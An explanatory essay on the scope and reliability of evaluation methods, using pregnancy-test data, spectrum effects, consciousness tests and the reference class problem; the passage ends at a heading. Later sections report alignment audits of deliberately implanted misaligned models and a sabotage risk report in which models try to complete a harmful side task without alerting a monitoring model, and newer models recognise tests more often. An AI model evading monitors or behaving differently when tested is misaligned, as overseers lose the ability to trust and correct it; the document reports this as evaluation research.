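# The scope and reliability of evaluation methods: what a test covers and how often it succeeds

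## What an evaluation method is, and the two questions to ask of it

An evaluation method is a procedure for finding out something about a system by testing it. Doctors use such methods on patients, engineers on bridges and software, psychologists on people, and AI developers on models they are about to release. People act on the results, so they need to know how far to trust them. That depends mostly on the answers to two questions. The first is which systems, conditions and conclusions the method is valid for, which is called its scope. The second is how likely a single use of the method is to achieve its aim, which is called its reliability.

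People easily confuse these notions with validity, consistency and coverage, and "reliability" has several established meanings that conflict. A home pregnancy test is a simple enough example to show how they all differ, and US regulators publish figures for it.

### From a method to a claim

A home pregnancy test detects human chorionic gonadotropin (hCG), a hormone the body produces in early pregnancy. The US Food and Drug Administration's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes one product, the MissLan digital test. The user holds an absorbent tip in urine for about ten seconds. Antibodies in the strip bind any hCG, and a coloured line forms. A light sensor reads the line, and within five minutes the screen shows "Pregnant", "Not Pregnant" or "Error". The cut-off is 10 milli-international units of hCG per millilitre of urine (10 mIU/mL).

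In a pregnancy test, the method is the repeatable procedure of dipping a particular kind of strip in a particular way and reading it by a particular rule. An application is one use of that procedure, such as a woman testing herself one morning. The result is the word on the screen. The claim is what someone concludes from that word, usually "I am pregnant" or "I am not".

A pregnancy test can work as designed and still lead its user to a false conclusion. According to *New discoveries on the biology and detection of human chorionic gonadotropin*, about a quarter of pregnancies fail at the first stages of implantation after briefly raising the hormone hCG, so a positive may come from a pregnancy that is already ending. A user who is pregnant may get a negative because the embryo implanted late. FDA's decision summary for a competing product, the ACESO test, includes a label warning that a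 positive can occur without any pregnancy, because the test detects low levels of hCG.

The psychologists Cronbach and Meehl wrote in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955) that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." People can draw several inferences from a single test, some sound and some not. From a positive pregnancy test, one can infer fairly directly that the urine contains at least 10 mIU/mL of hCG. Inferring that the woman is pregnant takes a further step, and inferring that she will have a baby takes a much longer one.

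The meaning of "method" varies between fields. JCGM, the joint committee behind the international vocabulary of measurement, uses it for a broad category of operations and uses "procedure" for instructions that an operator can follow. IUPAC, the international chemistry union, notes that the laboratory standard ISO/IEC 17025 uses "method" for the detailed instructions. The detailed sense is the useful one for judging reliability. "Ask the model hard questions" is too loose to be a method in this sense, because two people could both follow it and have very different chances of learning anything.

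### Four aims, and what success means for each

Nobody can say how likely a test is to succeed without knowing its purpose. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, therefore makes the purpose of a test the evaluator's first decision. Most purposes fall under one of four aims.

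One purpose of an evaluation method is to detect whether something, such as a fault, is present. Smoke alarms and pregnancy tests both do this. Each application succeeds if the method reports the thing when it is present, or doesn't report it when it is absent. A smoke alarm that sounds all day detects every fire but also sounds when there is none, so a user needs two figures: the detection rate (how often the method reports a fault when there is one) and the false-alarm rate (how often it reports a fault when there is none).

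Another aim is to bound a rate, which means showing that something happens no more often than a stated ceiling. An application succeeds if the true rate is under the ceiling and the ceiling is low enough to be useful, since a ceiling of 100% is always correct. In the MissLan study, 600 non-pregnant women tested themselves and none got a positive result. The false-alarm rate could still be above zero. If it were 0.5%, all 600 tests would come back negative about one time in twenty (0.995^600 ≈ 0.05), so the data support a ceiling of about 0.5% with 95% confidence.

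If an evaluator instead wants to estimate a quantity, the method succeeds when its estimate falls within a stated margin of the true value. A model's score on a few hundred questions usually matters as an estimate of how it would do on all questions of that kind. In its report AI 800-3, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses statistical models to estimate this "generalized accuracy" for 22 large language models on three sets of test questions, along with the uncertainty of each estimate.

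The remaining aim is to rank systems, which succeeds if the order is right. The order can be right even if every score is ten points too high. If all the leading models get 98% or 99% of the questions right, the test estimates their accuracy well but barely separates them, so the ranking can fail even though every score is accurate. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls such a test "saturated".

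The aim also affects how to run the test. Evaluators need to mark every model's answers by the same scheme to compare them, but they don't always need to use the same prompt. According to the Network's guidance, a prompt that happens to suit one model badly reveals little about what that model can do. Evaluators should keep the prompt fixed if they want to compare how models respond to it, but adapt it to each model if they want to know the most that model can do.

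### Scope and reliability

The scope of a method is the class of systems, conditions and claims for which it is valid. The MissLan test is used on human urine, and its maker had to establish the rest of its scope one condition at a time. The maker varied the urine's acidity from pH 4 to pH 9, varied its density, and added aspirin, caffeine, ethanol and two dozen other substances. None of these altered the results at the concentrations tested.

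Reliability is the probability that a single application, within that scope, achieves its aim. For this test, it depends heavily on the day of testing. The maker collected urine from 65 women on each of ten days, from eight days before the expected period to one day after it, and ultrasound later confirmed that all 65 were pregnant. The test detected 3% of the pregnancies eight days before the expected period, 40% at six days, 79% at five, 97% at four, and all of them from three days before onwards. The ACESO test has a very similar curve. Early tests miss pregnancies because hCG may not yet be detectable. According to FDA guidance to manufacturers, its first detectable traces appear around five days before the expected period in a 28-day cycle.

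The reliability figure for the MissLan test depends on its scope. The table sorts the same data by how wide a range of days each figure covers.

| | Lower reliability | Higher reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Wider stated scope | Any day from 8 days before the expected period to 1 day after: 474 of 650 tests positive (73%) | Empty: a test would have to detect nearly every pregnancy 8 days early |
| Narrower stated scope | Only the 8th day before: 2 of 65 (3%) | From 3 days before to 1 day after: 325 of 325 (100%) |

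The strip is identical in all three filled cells. Changing the wording on the box is enough to raise the figure from 73% to 100%. The new figure better matches the cases it describes, but no woman's chance of a correct answer improves, and a woman who wants to know eight days early now has no figure for her case. The bottom left cell shows that narrowing the claim only helps if it drops the hard cases.

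The 325 positives come from only 65 women, and 65 successes out of 65 are compatible with a true miss rate of about 4%. The 73% gives each of the ten days equal weight, but real users surely test more on some days than on others, and it is hard to say which mix of cases the probability should refer to.

A method's scope also includes the claims its results can support. Eight days before the expected period, a positive MissLan test is still good evidence of pregnancy because non-pregnant women rarely get one, but a negative is almost no evidence against it. That early, the test's scope includes concluding that a woman is pregnant, but not that she isn't.

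A reliability figure without a scope is therefore close to meaningless, though such figures are common. Makers of home pregnancy tests advertise 99% accuracy at about the date of the missed period. *Feasibility of continuous distal body temperature for passive, early pregnancy detection* reports that independent studies put most of the kits far lower, even weeks later. Specialists disagree even about accuracy on a given day. *From Cereal Grains to Immunochemistry*, a history of the home test, reports one estimate that a test needs a sensitivity of 12.5 mIU/mL to detect 95% of pregnancies on the day of the expected period, and another that a test half as sensitive, at 25 mIU/mL, would detect 99%.

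### Validity, consistency and coverage

Validity concerns whether a result supports a particular claim. As Cronbach and Meehl held, it is a property of the inference from result to claim, and scope describes where that inference holds. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses three types of validity that recur in AI work. Construct validity is whether the test measures what it is supposed to measure. Content validity is whether it covers all the relevant aspects of that thing. External validity is whether the findings carry over to other settings. The paper leaves out a fourth type, criterion validity, which is agreement with an accepted standard, because no accepted standard exists for the AI behaviours it covers. The pregnancy test figures above are so clear largely because ultrasound provides such a standard, and AI evaluators mostly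 lack an equivalent.

High accuracy does not establish that a method is valid either. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that no universal accuracy threshold could do so, and proposes a "validity case", a reasoned account of the evidence for each consequential claim. A method can also be valid but unreliable. For example, a positive MissLan result five days before the expected period is good evidence of pregnancy, but the test misses about one pregnancy in five at that stage.

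Consistency is agreement between repeated results. The MissLan maker added known amounts of hCG to urine and had three operators test each sample repeatedly. At 10 mIU/mL, all 150 tests of the early-detection model, used midstream, were positive. At 7 mIU/mL, 80 were positive and 70 negative, which is close to the least consistent result possible. At 5 mIU/mL, all 150 were negative, so a pregnant woman with that much hCG in her urine could repeat the test and get the same wrong result each time. The ACESO test gave 76 positives and 74 negatives at 5 mIU/mL. It is much less consistent than MissLan at that level, but it would detect about half of the pregnancies that MissLan would miss every time.

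Coverage is the share of the relevant inputs, behaviours or conditions that the test cases exercise. It is close to what Cronbach and Meehl called content validity, which an investigator establishes by defining a universe of possible test items and sampling from it systematically. Scope is the range over which the testers' conclusions hold. It can be much larger than what they tested if they sampled well, or smaller if the test cases exercised a condition but could not have revealed a fault there.

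### Other meanings of "reliability"

In psychometrics, the theory of psychological measurement, "reliability" means consistency, and some AI papers use the word the same way. In *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025), an AI judge scored answers to nineteen short rheumatology cases in two separate runs, and the two sets of scores agreed fairly well (0.83 and 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement). The paper calls this agreement the instrument's reliability and treats whether the scores track the quality of the answers or any harm to patients as a separate question.

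Engineers apply the word "reliability" to the product. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) uses it to mean whether a system can be depended on to do its job for a given length of time under given operating conditions. Researchers at Princeton University used it in a similar sense when they urged NIST to make reliability a main objective of AI evaluation. They wanted tests to measure whether the AI system is dependable as well as accurate. A test can be reliable even if the system it tests is not. If an AI agent fails at random on half its tasks, a good test will detect that nearly every time.

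Epistemologists call a way of forming beliefs reliable if it tends to produce true ones. This is the closest sense to the one used here, the probability that an application of a method succeeds, but an application may aim at something other than a true belief, such as a correct ranking. Software testers have their own technical definitions of "reliable" and "valid".

### The main kinds of AI evaluation

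In AI, the target system (the thing under test) includes the trained model, its settings, the tools it can use, the safeguards around it and the instructions its operator has given it. If any of these changes, the system may fall outside the scope of an earlier test.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as a standardised test on a fixed set of tasks that evaluators use to measure and compare AI systems. Evaluators usually use benchmarks to estimate a quantity and to rank systems.

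In red teaming, testers deliberately search for weaknesses in a system, often by looking for inputs that make a model misbehave. They choose each step based on what they have seen so far.

A capability evaluation measures how well a model performs certain tasks, such as answering graduate-level science questions. Many of these evaluations use benchmarks. The hard part is elicitation, which means getting a model to show an ability it has. A model may do poorly under default settings on a task it could do with better prompting.

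An alignment audit investigates whether a model has hidden or unintended goals or behaviours. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) credits the term to Marks and colleagues, who in 2025 deliberately trained a misaligned model and compared how well different techniques helped to diagnose it. *AuditBench* (2026) extends the approach to 56 models with 14 kinds of implanted behaviour, including secret geopolitical loyalties.

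The terminology is not settled. The Network's guidance calls a single set of tasks an "evaluation" and notes that others call it a "benchmark" and use "evaluation" for the whole activity. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), NIST was still inviting comments in August 2026, on a draft open until 6 October, about what "testing", "evaluation", "validation" and "verification" mean for AI.

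Deployment means putting a system into operational use, and deployment conditions are the users, inputs, tools and surroundings it then meets. The MissLan maker could check the corresponding step for its test directly by comparing the results of 400 women who tested their own urine with those of professionals who tested the same samples. The results agreed in all 400 cases. Users of a general-purpose AI system may ask it for almost anything, and its developers typically cannot anticipate and test every use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world.

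## Scope and the class of systems a test is valid for

Whoever tests a system has to decide where the result stops applying. A scope statement records that decision by naming the systems tested, the conditions of the test and the claim the result supports. A fair scope statement for the MissLan pregnancy test would be that when women test their own urine no earlier than three days before their expected period, a positive or negative result is good evidence about whether they are pregnant.

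The class of systems a test is valid for depends on the claim being tested. Some testicular tumours produce hCG, so a man can get a positive result on a pregnancy test. If the claim is that the urine contains hCG, the test has worked and men are within its scope. Men are outside its scope if the claim is that the user is pregnant.

An evaluator can define the class by listing the systems already checked, or by naming the mechanism that makes the test work and including every system that has it. The maker of the pregnancy test used both methods. Its checks on acidity and added substances amount to a list, but it didn't need to test left-handed women separately because the antibodies bind hCG the same way whoever produced it. A list is safe, but it gives no guidance about systems that aren't on it. Naming a mechanism also covers systems nobody has checked, but an evaluator who misunderstands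 why the test works will define the wrong class.

### Limits in measurement and chemistry

Metrology, the science of measurement, has standard terms for the conditions in a scope statement. In JCGM's international vocabulary, a measuring interval is the set of values that an instrument can measure with a stated uncertainty under defined conditions. A bathroom scale may show a number for a letter, but the letter's weight is outside the scale's measuring interval. An influence quantity is a quantity, other than the one being measured, that changes the relation between the reading and the result. The vocabulary's example is the temperature of a micrometer used to measure a rod's length. The rod's temperature is not an influence quantity, because it can be part of the definition of what is being measured, such as the rod's length at 20 °C.

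By the same reasoning, an awkward prompt is an influence quantity if the claim is about the most an AI model can do, but not if it is about how the model responds to ordinary users, who often write awkward prompts.

Analytical chemists have to account for the matrix, the material around the substance they are measuring. A procedure that measures nitrogen well in water may fail in blood serum, where other compounds interfere. Eurachem, a network of European laboratories, therefore advises chemists to establish the range over which a method works, whether it responds to other substances, and how well it withstands small deliberate changes to the procedure. The laboratory standard ISO/IEC 17025 requires laboratories to validate even a standard method if they modify it or use it outside its intended scope.

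Chemists can check whether a test works on a new material because they can make their own known cases. For example, they add a measured amount of nitrogen to serum and see whether the procedure detects it. AI researchers do something similar when they plant faults in models. Extending a test is much harder when nobody can produce or recognise a known case in the new material.

### How accuracy changes with the patients

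According to *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, Ransohoff and Feinstein reported in 1978 that a medical test's detection and false-alarm rates could differ between groups of patients, depending for instance on the disease's severity and location in the body. These differences are now called spectrum effects. Before then, doctors had hoped that a test's detection rate depended only on the disease, so that a figure from one hospital would hold everywhere.

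Suppose a test detects 95% of severe cases of a disease and 50% of mild ones. Among people without the disease, it gives a false alarm to 20% of those with a similar condition and 2% of everyone else. A hospital evaluates the test on its own patients, and a family doctor then uses it on the general public.

| | Hospital | General public |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases that are severe | 80% | 20% |
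| Detection rate | 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% = 86% | 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 50% = 59% |
| Share of people without the disease who have a similar condition | 50% | 5% |
| False-alarm rate | 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 2% = 11% | 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 2% = 2.9% |

The same test now misses 41% of cases instead of 14%, though its false-alarm rate has fallen. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) describes both changes as typical when a test moves to a population where the disease is rarer.

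Real differences can be larger. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* cites a meta-analysis of magnetic resonance imaging for ruptured silicone breast implants, in which accuracy was 14 times higher in studies of patients with symptoms than in the comparison studies. The figure presumably compares odds ratios, since a percentage could hardly rise that much. Both results can be correct for the patients studied, but it is a mistake to quote one group's result for the other.

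*An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* concludes that a detection rate has no definite value until someone specifies which people with the disease it refers to. Besides severity, the paper cites cut-offs as a reason. Most tests turn a continuous quantity into a yes or no, so the rate depends on how many patients lie near the cut-off.

The family doctor can calculate the new detection rate from the new mix of patients if the 95% and 50% figures hold everywhere. They may not, because mild cases in the general public may be milder than the mild cases that reach a hospital. The calculation would then be wrong, and only a study of the general public would reveal the error.

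Psychologists call the missing assumption measurement invariance. A test is invariant across groups if people with the same level of a trait have the same chances of each score, whichever group they belong to:

P(score | trait, group) = P(score | trait)

A simple model of a score is a + b × trait + random error. Suppose an arithmetic test consists of word problems in English, and recent immigrants score six points lower than native speakers of equal arithmetic ability. Then b is the same in both groups, but a is six points lower for the immigrants. The test still ranks immigrants correctly against each other, but a comparison between the groups is off by six points, so invariance can hold for one claim and fail for another.

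Psychologists look for such failures by comparing questions. If one question is unusually hard for a group, given how its members did on the others, something other than arithmetic ability is probably affecting their answers. This only works if most of the questions are fair. If poor English makes every question equally harder for the immigrants, the data look just as they would if the immigrants were worse at arithmetic. Comparing questions can't expose a bias they all share, and tests for consciousness have the same weakness.

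### Tests for consciousness

A test for consciousness is meant to show whether a person, animal or machine has subjective experience. Bayne, Seth and colleagues, in *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond* (2024), classify such tests along four dimensions. The target population is the kind of system the test applies to. Sensitivity is how often the test detects consciousness when it is present, and specificity is how well it avoids false alarms. Rational confidence is how well founded the estimates of sensitivity and specificity are. This last dimension is unusual, and it is useful because it distinguishes a test that performs badly from one whose performance is unknown.

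The table describes four of the tests, using details from Bayne and colleagues and from Negro and Mudrik's survey in *Testing for consciousness beyond consensus cases*.

| Test | Procedure | Designed for | State of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command following | A patient in a brain scanner is asked to imagine playing tennis or walking through their home, and passes if the brain activity resembles that of healthy people | Unresponsive patients | In clinical use |
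| Perturbational complexity index | A magnetic pulse stimulates the brain, and electrodes record how complex the response is | Unresponsive patients | Predicts recovery of consciousness very well |
| Unlimited associative learning | An animal has to learn about new combinations of stimuli, across a time gap, and relearn when their value reverses | Animals | Researchers have run only parts of it |
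| AI consciousness test | An AI system trained without material about consciousness passes if it starts speculating about it | AI systems | Hypothetical |

Command following shows how much a test's accuracy depends on the population being tested. In humans, false alarms are rare, because an unconscious patient is very unlikely to imagine playing tennis when asked. Misses are probably common, since a conscious patient may not hear or understand the instruction. For AI systems, Bayne and colleagues expect false alarms to be common and misses to be rare. Many programs follow commands, so passing the test is little evidence that a program is conscious.

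They conclude that no test exists for many of the populations that most need one. Validating a test means comparing its results with known answers, and tests are most needed where no answers are known. Unresponsive patients are a partial exception, because some recover and researchers can then check whether an earlier test predicted the recovery. Researchers have no comparable outcome for infants, octopuses or AI systems.

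The known cases may also be of the wrong kind. Browning and Veit (2020), in *The Measurement Problem of Consciousness*, point out that researchers usually develop indicators by comparing conscious and unconscious processing within humans. In one procedure, people learn to blink at a tone that comes some time before a puff of air, but they fail to learn this if the experimenter hides the signal from conscious perception. This learning distinguishes conscious from unconscious processing in people who are conscious anyway. It may not distinguish conscious creatures from creatures with no experience at all, and researchers can't check because they have no agreed example of an animal without experience.

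Bayne and colleagues consider three ways to validate a new test for consciousness. The first is to argue that it is a variant of an accepted test, as when researchers treat imagining tennis on command like squeezing a hand on command. This is sensible, but it can't validate a test for populations where the accepted version doesn't work. The second is to derive the test from a theory of consciousness. But at least 22 theories have serious support, most of them describe adult humans, and confirming any of them seems to require already having tests for consciousness.

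The paper favours what it calls the iterative natural kind strategy. This strategy assumes that consciousness is a natural kind, a category whose members share many properties because they have the same underlying nature, as samples of gold do. Researchers begin with several plausible tests in healthy adults, who can report their experiences, and place more trust in the tests that agree. They carry that trust over to a neighbouring population, such as unresponsive patients, and add any new tests that apply there. If one of the original tests now disagrees with the rest, they trust it less, even for healthy adults. They then repeat the process with a more distant population.

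The thermometer is the example to follow here. People first judged thermometers by whether they agreed with the sense of hot and cold, and later trusted thermometers over that sense when the two disagreed. Even then, thermometers still showed that boiling water was hotter than ice.

In *To test the boundaries of consciousness, study animals* (2024), Brown, Paul and Birch accept the strategy but object to the order. They ask what "distance" from a healthy adult means, since the strategy doesn't determine whether a language model, which shares our language, is closer to us than an octopus, which has a brain. They want the first phase to include a wide range of animals, because many tests can be applied to many species at different ages, and the resulting data would show which tests agree. They also complain that the original paper leaves out nearly all the tests that animal researchers use,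 including tests of how animals weigh pain against reward and whether they know how certain they are.

In their reply, *Animals and the iterative natural kind strategy*, Bayne, Seth and colleagues (2024) deny that they meant to leave animals until last, but they still give priority to healthy adults. For example, researchers associate rapid eye movements during sleep with dreaming only because people described their dreams after waking. Bayne and colleagues also ask which animals would be included in the first phase, since few people would want to assume that placozoans, tiny animals without a nervous system, are conscious.

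Both sides are partly right, but they are largely addressing different problems. Data from fifty species could show much better than data from patients that a dozen tests respond to one underlying property. But the species data couldn't show that this property is consciousness rather than, say, general learning ability. At present, only people who can describe their experience can provide the evidence linking it to consciousness. Starting with animals early seems right for finding a shared property, provided the sample also includes humans so that the property can be identified.

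### The extrapolator's circle

There is a general argument that no such strategy can work. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls it the extrapolator's circle, and critics of animal research made it before him. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott quotes Steel's version, about whether a cause found in one population operates in another. The argument, adapted to tests, is as follows.

1. A test's record on familiar systems supports using it on a new kind of system only if the two kinds are alike in the respects that make the test work.
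2. Nobody can simply assume that they are alike, because different kinds of systems usually differ in ways that could matter.
3. So someone has to check, in the new kind of system, that what the test detects goes together with what the tester wants to know.
4. Checking this requires knowing the answer for the new systems by some other means.
5. Anyone who knows the answer by other means doesn't need the test.

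If the argument is sound, a test is either unsupported or unnecessary outside the class of systems whose answers people already know.

The last premise is too strong. Testers used ultrasound to get the known answers for the MissLan test, and the strip is still useful to people who haven't had a scan. If testers can learn the answer for a few members of a class, even with great effort, they can validate an easier test for the rest. Circularity is a problem only when the answer is unavailable for every member of the class, as seems to be the case for consciousness in octopuses and AI systems.

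Steel's own reply is to dispute the fourth premise, arguing that partial knowledge of the new system may be enough if it covers the right part. The example is aflatoxin, a toxin from mould that causes liver cancer in rats but was not found to in mice. People exposed to it had more liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which causes the same disease. An experiment on humans would have been unethical, so researchers compared how the three species process the toxin. Trott recounts that mice neutralise it very effectively in the second phase of their metabolism, while rats and humans don't. Human cells in the laboratory also showed the same kind of DNA damage as rats. These similarities made rats a better guide than mice to the toxin's effect on humans.

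Steel calls this comparative process tracing. If every route from the cause to the outcome passes through one late stage, researchers can compare the species at that stage alone, without tracing the whole process in humans, because any earlier difference that affects the outcome would show up there.

Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, describes a limit of this approach. In the aflatoxin case, people had already been exposed and developed cancer, and the question was whether the exposure had caused the cancer. Policy makers usually want to predict something that hasn't happened yet. Suppose free bed nets reduced malaria in one region, and a government wants to know whether they would do so in another. The nets only help if people hang them over their beds, and in some places people have used them for fishing. If no one in the new region has ever had a net, data about the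 region as it is now can't show how often people there would hang one up. Handing out nets would answer the question, but the government hoped to avoid that experiment. Khosrowi suggests gathering other evidence, such as testing the insecticide on local mosquitoes and asking residents what they would do with a net, but notes that people may be wrong about their own future behaviour or have reasons to mislead.

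So a shared mechanism can resolve the circularity if researchers understand the mechanism in the familiar systems and can observe the important part of it in the new ones. They can do this for pregnancy tests and aflatoxin, but not yet for consciousness, because they don't agree on what the mechanism is in humans and so don't know which stage to compare.

In *Extrapolating other consciousnesses*, Negro and Mudrik propose combining two arguments for consciousness in animals. The first, that consciousness best explains an animal's behaviour, is circular, they say, because it assumes that the link between behaviour and consciousness found in humans also holds in the animal. The second, from the animal's similarity to humans, avoids that assumption but leaves open whether the remaining differences matter. In the combined argument, the similarities suggest the hypothesis that the animal is conscious,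 and the hypothesis's explanatory merits, such as simplicity, support it. If a behaviour goes with consciousness in humans, evolution needs fewer changes to produce the same link in a related species than to produce the behaviour there without consciousness.

That argument is reasonable for monkeys but much weaker for octopuses, whose last common ancestor with humans lived over 500 million years ago. It doesn't apply to AI systems, which have no common ancestor with us. Negro and Mudrik accept that their method can't settle the question while scientists lack good models of consciousness in humans.

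The stepwise strategy of Bayne and colleagues uses agreement between tests that worked in the previous population in place of known answers in the new one. That agreement is stronger evidence if the tests go wrong for different reasons. Suppose three tests each wrongly pass one unconscious system in ten. If their errors are independent, only one in a thousand will pass all three, but if all three tests respond to wakefulness, they will wrongly pass the same systems, and one in ten will still pass all three. Brown and colleagues raise this worry about the perturbational complexity index, which may track functional states such as coma and wakefulness rather than experience.

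Errors can also accumulate. If each step to a new population has a 90% chance of being sound, a chain of five has a 59% chance (0.9^5). The circle doesn't prove that such a chain is worthless, though its conclusion suggests so. Still, a test deserves much less confidence after five steps than at the start.

### When a changed AI model is still the same target system

AI developers face a milder version of the problem every few weeks. They test a model, then give it a new tool, rewrite its instructions or replace it with a successor, and have to decide whether the old results still apply. A company can change nearly everything behind a product and keep its name, so developers can't rely on the name to decide.

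A better criterion is whether the change affects anything the original inference depended on. The same change can then invalidate one result but not another. If a model got long multiplications wrong in a test, giving it a calculator makes that result obsolete but doesn't affect a result about its French vocabulary. An instruction to answer in one sentence could greatly lower a model's score on hard problems but barely affect its score on simple facts, because the model may need to work through the hard problems in writing.

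Even a single setting can change both how often a model succeeds at a test and which of two models looks more capable. Anthropic (2025) published a pilot report on sabotage risk, meaning the risk that a model's own misaligned actions contribute to a catastrophe. In one of its tests, a model had to complete a harmful side task without arousing the suspicion of a second model that was monitoring it. When the monitor could read the model's extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4 never succeeded, while the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 succeeded in 11% of attempts. Opus 4 succeeded more often than Sonnet 3.7 in the other two settings: 17% against 11% with extended reasoning switched off, and 26% against 16% with a private scratchpad.

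The same report contains an unusually explicit scope statement. It concludes that the sabotage risk from Opus 4 is very low but not negligible, and extends the conclusion to later models that meet certain conditions. Among the changes that would put it in doubt without further investigation are:

- a newly fine-tuned model in broad use, unless the change is a small patch that used less than 5% of the original fine-tuning compute and that Anthropic doesn't expect to alter its alignment;
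- an improvement in reasoning worth at least three months of early-2025 progress over Opus 4;
- a model with at least five times as much reinforcement learning (training by reward) as the last covered model, or with gains equivalent to a fivefold increase in pretraining compute;
- a deployment relevant to the risks in which fewer than 25 technical staff can see what the model is doing;
- a study showing that a model no more capable than Opus 4 could get past the full set of audit methods and cause one of the harms.

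Some of these conditions have nothing to do with the model. Opus 4 could fall outside the scope of its own risk report with no change to its weights, if Anthropic deployed it with less supervision or if someone discovered something new about the audit. A scope statement is partly a claim about what people know, so the scope can shrink when they learn more.

The conditions also use two different baselines. The fivefold limit on training is measured from the previous model, so two successive models, each with four times as much training as the one before, would both pass, even though the second had sixteen times as much as the original. The limit on reasoning improvements is always measured against Opus 4, which prevents that kind of drift.

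Anthropic applied the conditions to three models. It found that Opus 4.1 was covered, after a lighter audit found no major new concerns. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were not covered, because both recognised tests more often than Opus 4 did, and Sonnet 4.5 was also more capable. Anthropic had released both before it finished the report, so the report did not cover the company's newest models when it was published.

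*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), by the independent evaluator METR, agreed that Opus 4.1 was within scope and that risk would be low for other models within that scope. METR relied partly on details about the models that Anthropic withheld from the public version, so outside readers can't fully repeat the judgement. METR was less convinced by the evidence that the audit methods work. Auditors had caught misbehaviour planted in test models, but METR noted that the behaviours were broad, common and easy to trigger, and thought the results were little evidence of how well audits catch rarer or subtler ones. A detection rate measured on severe cases may not hold for mild ones, which is known as a spectrum effect.

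The exemption for small patches comes closest to the extrapolator's circle. Anthropic acknowledges that small amounts of fine-tuning can significantly change a model's alignment, so it exempts a patch from a new audit only if it expects the patch to leave alignment unchanged, which is what the audit would have tested. For larger changes, Anthropic suggests repeating part of the audit. This is better, and similar to comparing rats and humans at one stage of metabolism, but it depends on having chosen tests that would detect a difference.

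## Reliability and the probability that one application succeeds

A single application of a test either achieves its aim or doesn't. Suppose a bank's chatbot has a flaw that lets one customer see another's balance, and a red-teamer spends an afternoon looking for it. Someone could sensibly say beforehand that she has a 40% chance of finding it, meaning that afternoons like hers turn up flaws like this one 40% of the time. The figure describes that group of afternoons and can't be a fact about hers alone, because hers happens only once. The difficulty is deciding which afternoons and flaws are similar enough to include in the group.

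This difficulty also arises in process reliabilism, a theory of justified belief that Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), the theory holds that a belief is justified if the mental process that caused it mostly produces true beliefs. Perception and memory usually qualify, while wishful thinking and guesswork don't.

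Alston (1995), in *How to Think about Reliability*, argues that reliability in this sense is a disposition, like the elasticity of a rubber band that nobody has stretched yet. A new thermometer can be perfectly reliable before anyone uses it. Past results are only evidence of reliability, so a test that worked the one time it was used is not necessarily 100% reliable.

### The generality problem

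*The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman, 1998) gives the example of a woman called Smith who looks out of a window, sees a maple tree and believes that there is a maple nearby. Her act belongs to several types: seeing, classifying a tree by the shape of its leaves, and identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction (the window pane). People are generally very bad at the last of these, but Smith succeeded because glass is transparent. The same argument applies to tests.

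1. A single run happens once, so it has no success rate of its own.
2. Its reliability must therefore be the success rate of some type of run that it belongs to.
3. Every run belongs to indefinitely many types, and their success rates differ widely.
4. No principle picks out one of these types as the relevant one.
5. So a single run has no definite reliability.

Nearly everyone in the debate accepts the first three premises and argues about the fourth.

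To return to the bank, suppose the red-teamer's firm has records of 320 earlier sessions on chatbots that turned out to have such a flaw. Her afternoon belongs to all of these types:

| Type of run | Share that found the flaw |
|---|---|
| Any session by the firm | 60% |
| A session of four hours or less | 40% |
| A session on a chatbot that can look up accounts | 75% |
| A session by a tester in her first year | 30% |
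| This session alone | 0% or 100% |

The top row is too broad because it gives the same figure for the firm's best tester working for a week and a trainee working for an hour. The bottom row is too narrow because it only restates whether she found the flaw. The three rows in between are all reasonable, but their figures differ.

Conee and Feldman set three conditions for a solution. It has to follow a general principle instead of picking types case by case to match what people already think. The types it selects must have success rates that fit how well justified the beliefs are. And it can't bring in another standard indirectly, for instance by sorting beliefs into those based on good evidence and those based on bad.

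### The reference class problem

Statisticians have a similar problem when they estimate the probability of a single event. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, adapt a definition of it from the philosopher Alan Hájek (2007). It rests on these steps:

1. Data give rates only for groups with enough members to sample, and never for one individual.
2. An individual can belong to several such groups, none of which contains another.
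3. These groups can have different rates.
4. Too few cases may fall in the overlap between the groups to measure a rate there.
5. So the data can support several different probabilities for the same individual, with nothing to decide between them.

One example is a rodeo with a thousand spectators, only ten of whom paid. Nine of the ten Boy Scouts in the crowd paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian Boy Scout. The probability that he sneaked in is 99% based on the whole crowd, 10% based on the Scouts and 33% based on the Canadians.

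The numbers in this example are enough to show that Alfred paid. Nine Scouts and two Canadians paid, which would make eleven people if the groups didn't overlap. Only ten people paid, so someone who paid must be both a Scout and a Canadian, and Alfred is the only person who is both. Real data rarely settle an individual case this way, but a little information about how groups overlap can be more useful than any number of averages.

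Baumann (2009), in *Reliabilism*, argues that the generality problem is a special case of the reference class problem, which would remain even if everyone agreed on how to describe the process. Suppose Ernie looks at a real barn and correctly believes that it is a barn. All the other barns on that farm are fakes, no other farm in the village has any fakes, and the county's other villages are full of them. Whether looking is a reliable way for Ernie to identify barns depends on whether the relevant area is the farm, the village or the county. Red teaming raises both problems, because a tester's method can be described in different ways, and even a minute-by-minute record of what she did would not settle which population of chatbots her success rate should refer to.

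### Attempts to find the one right type

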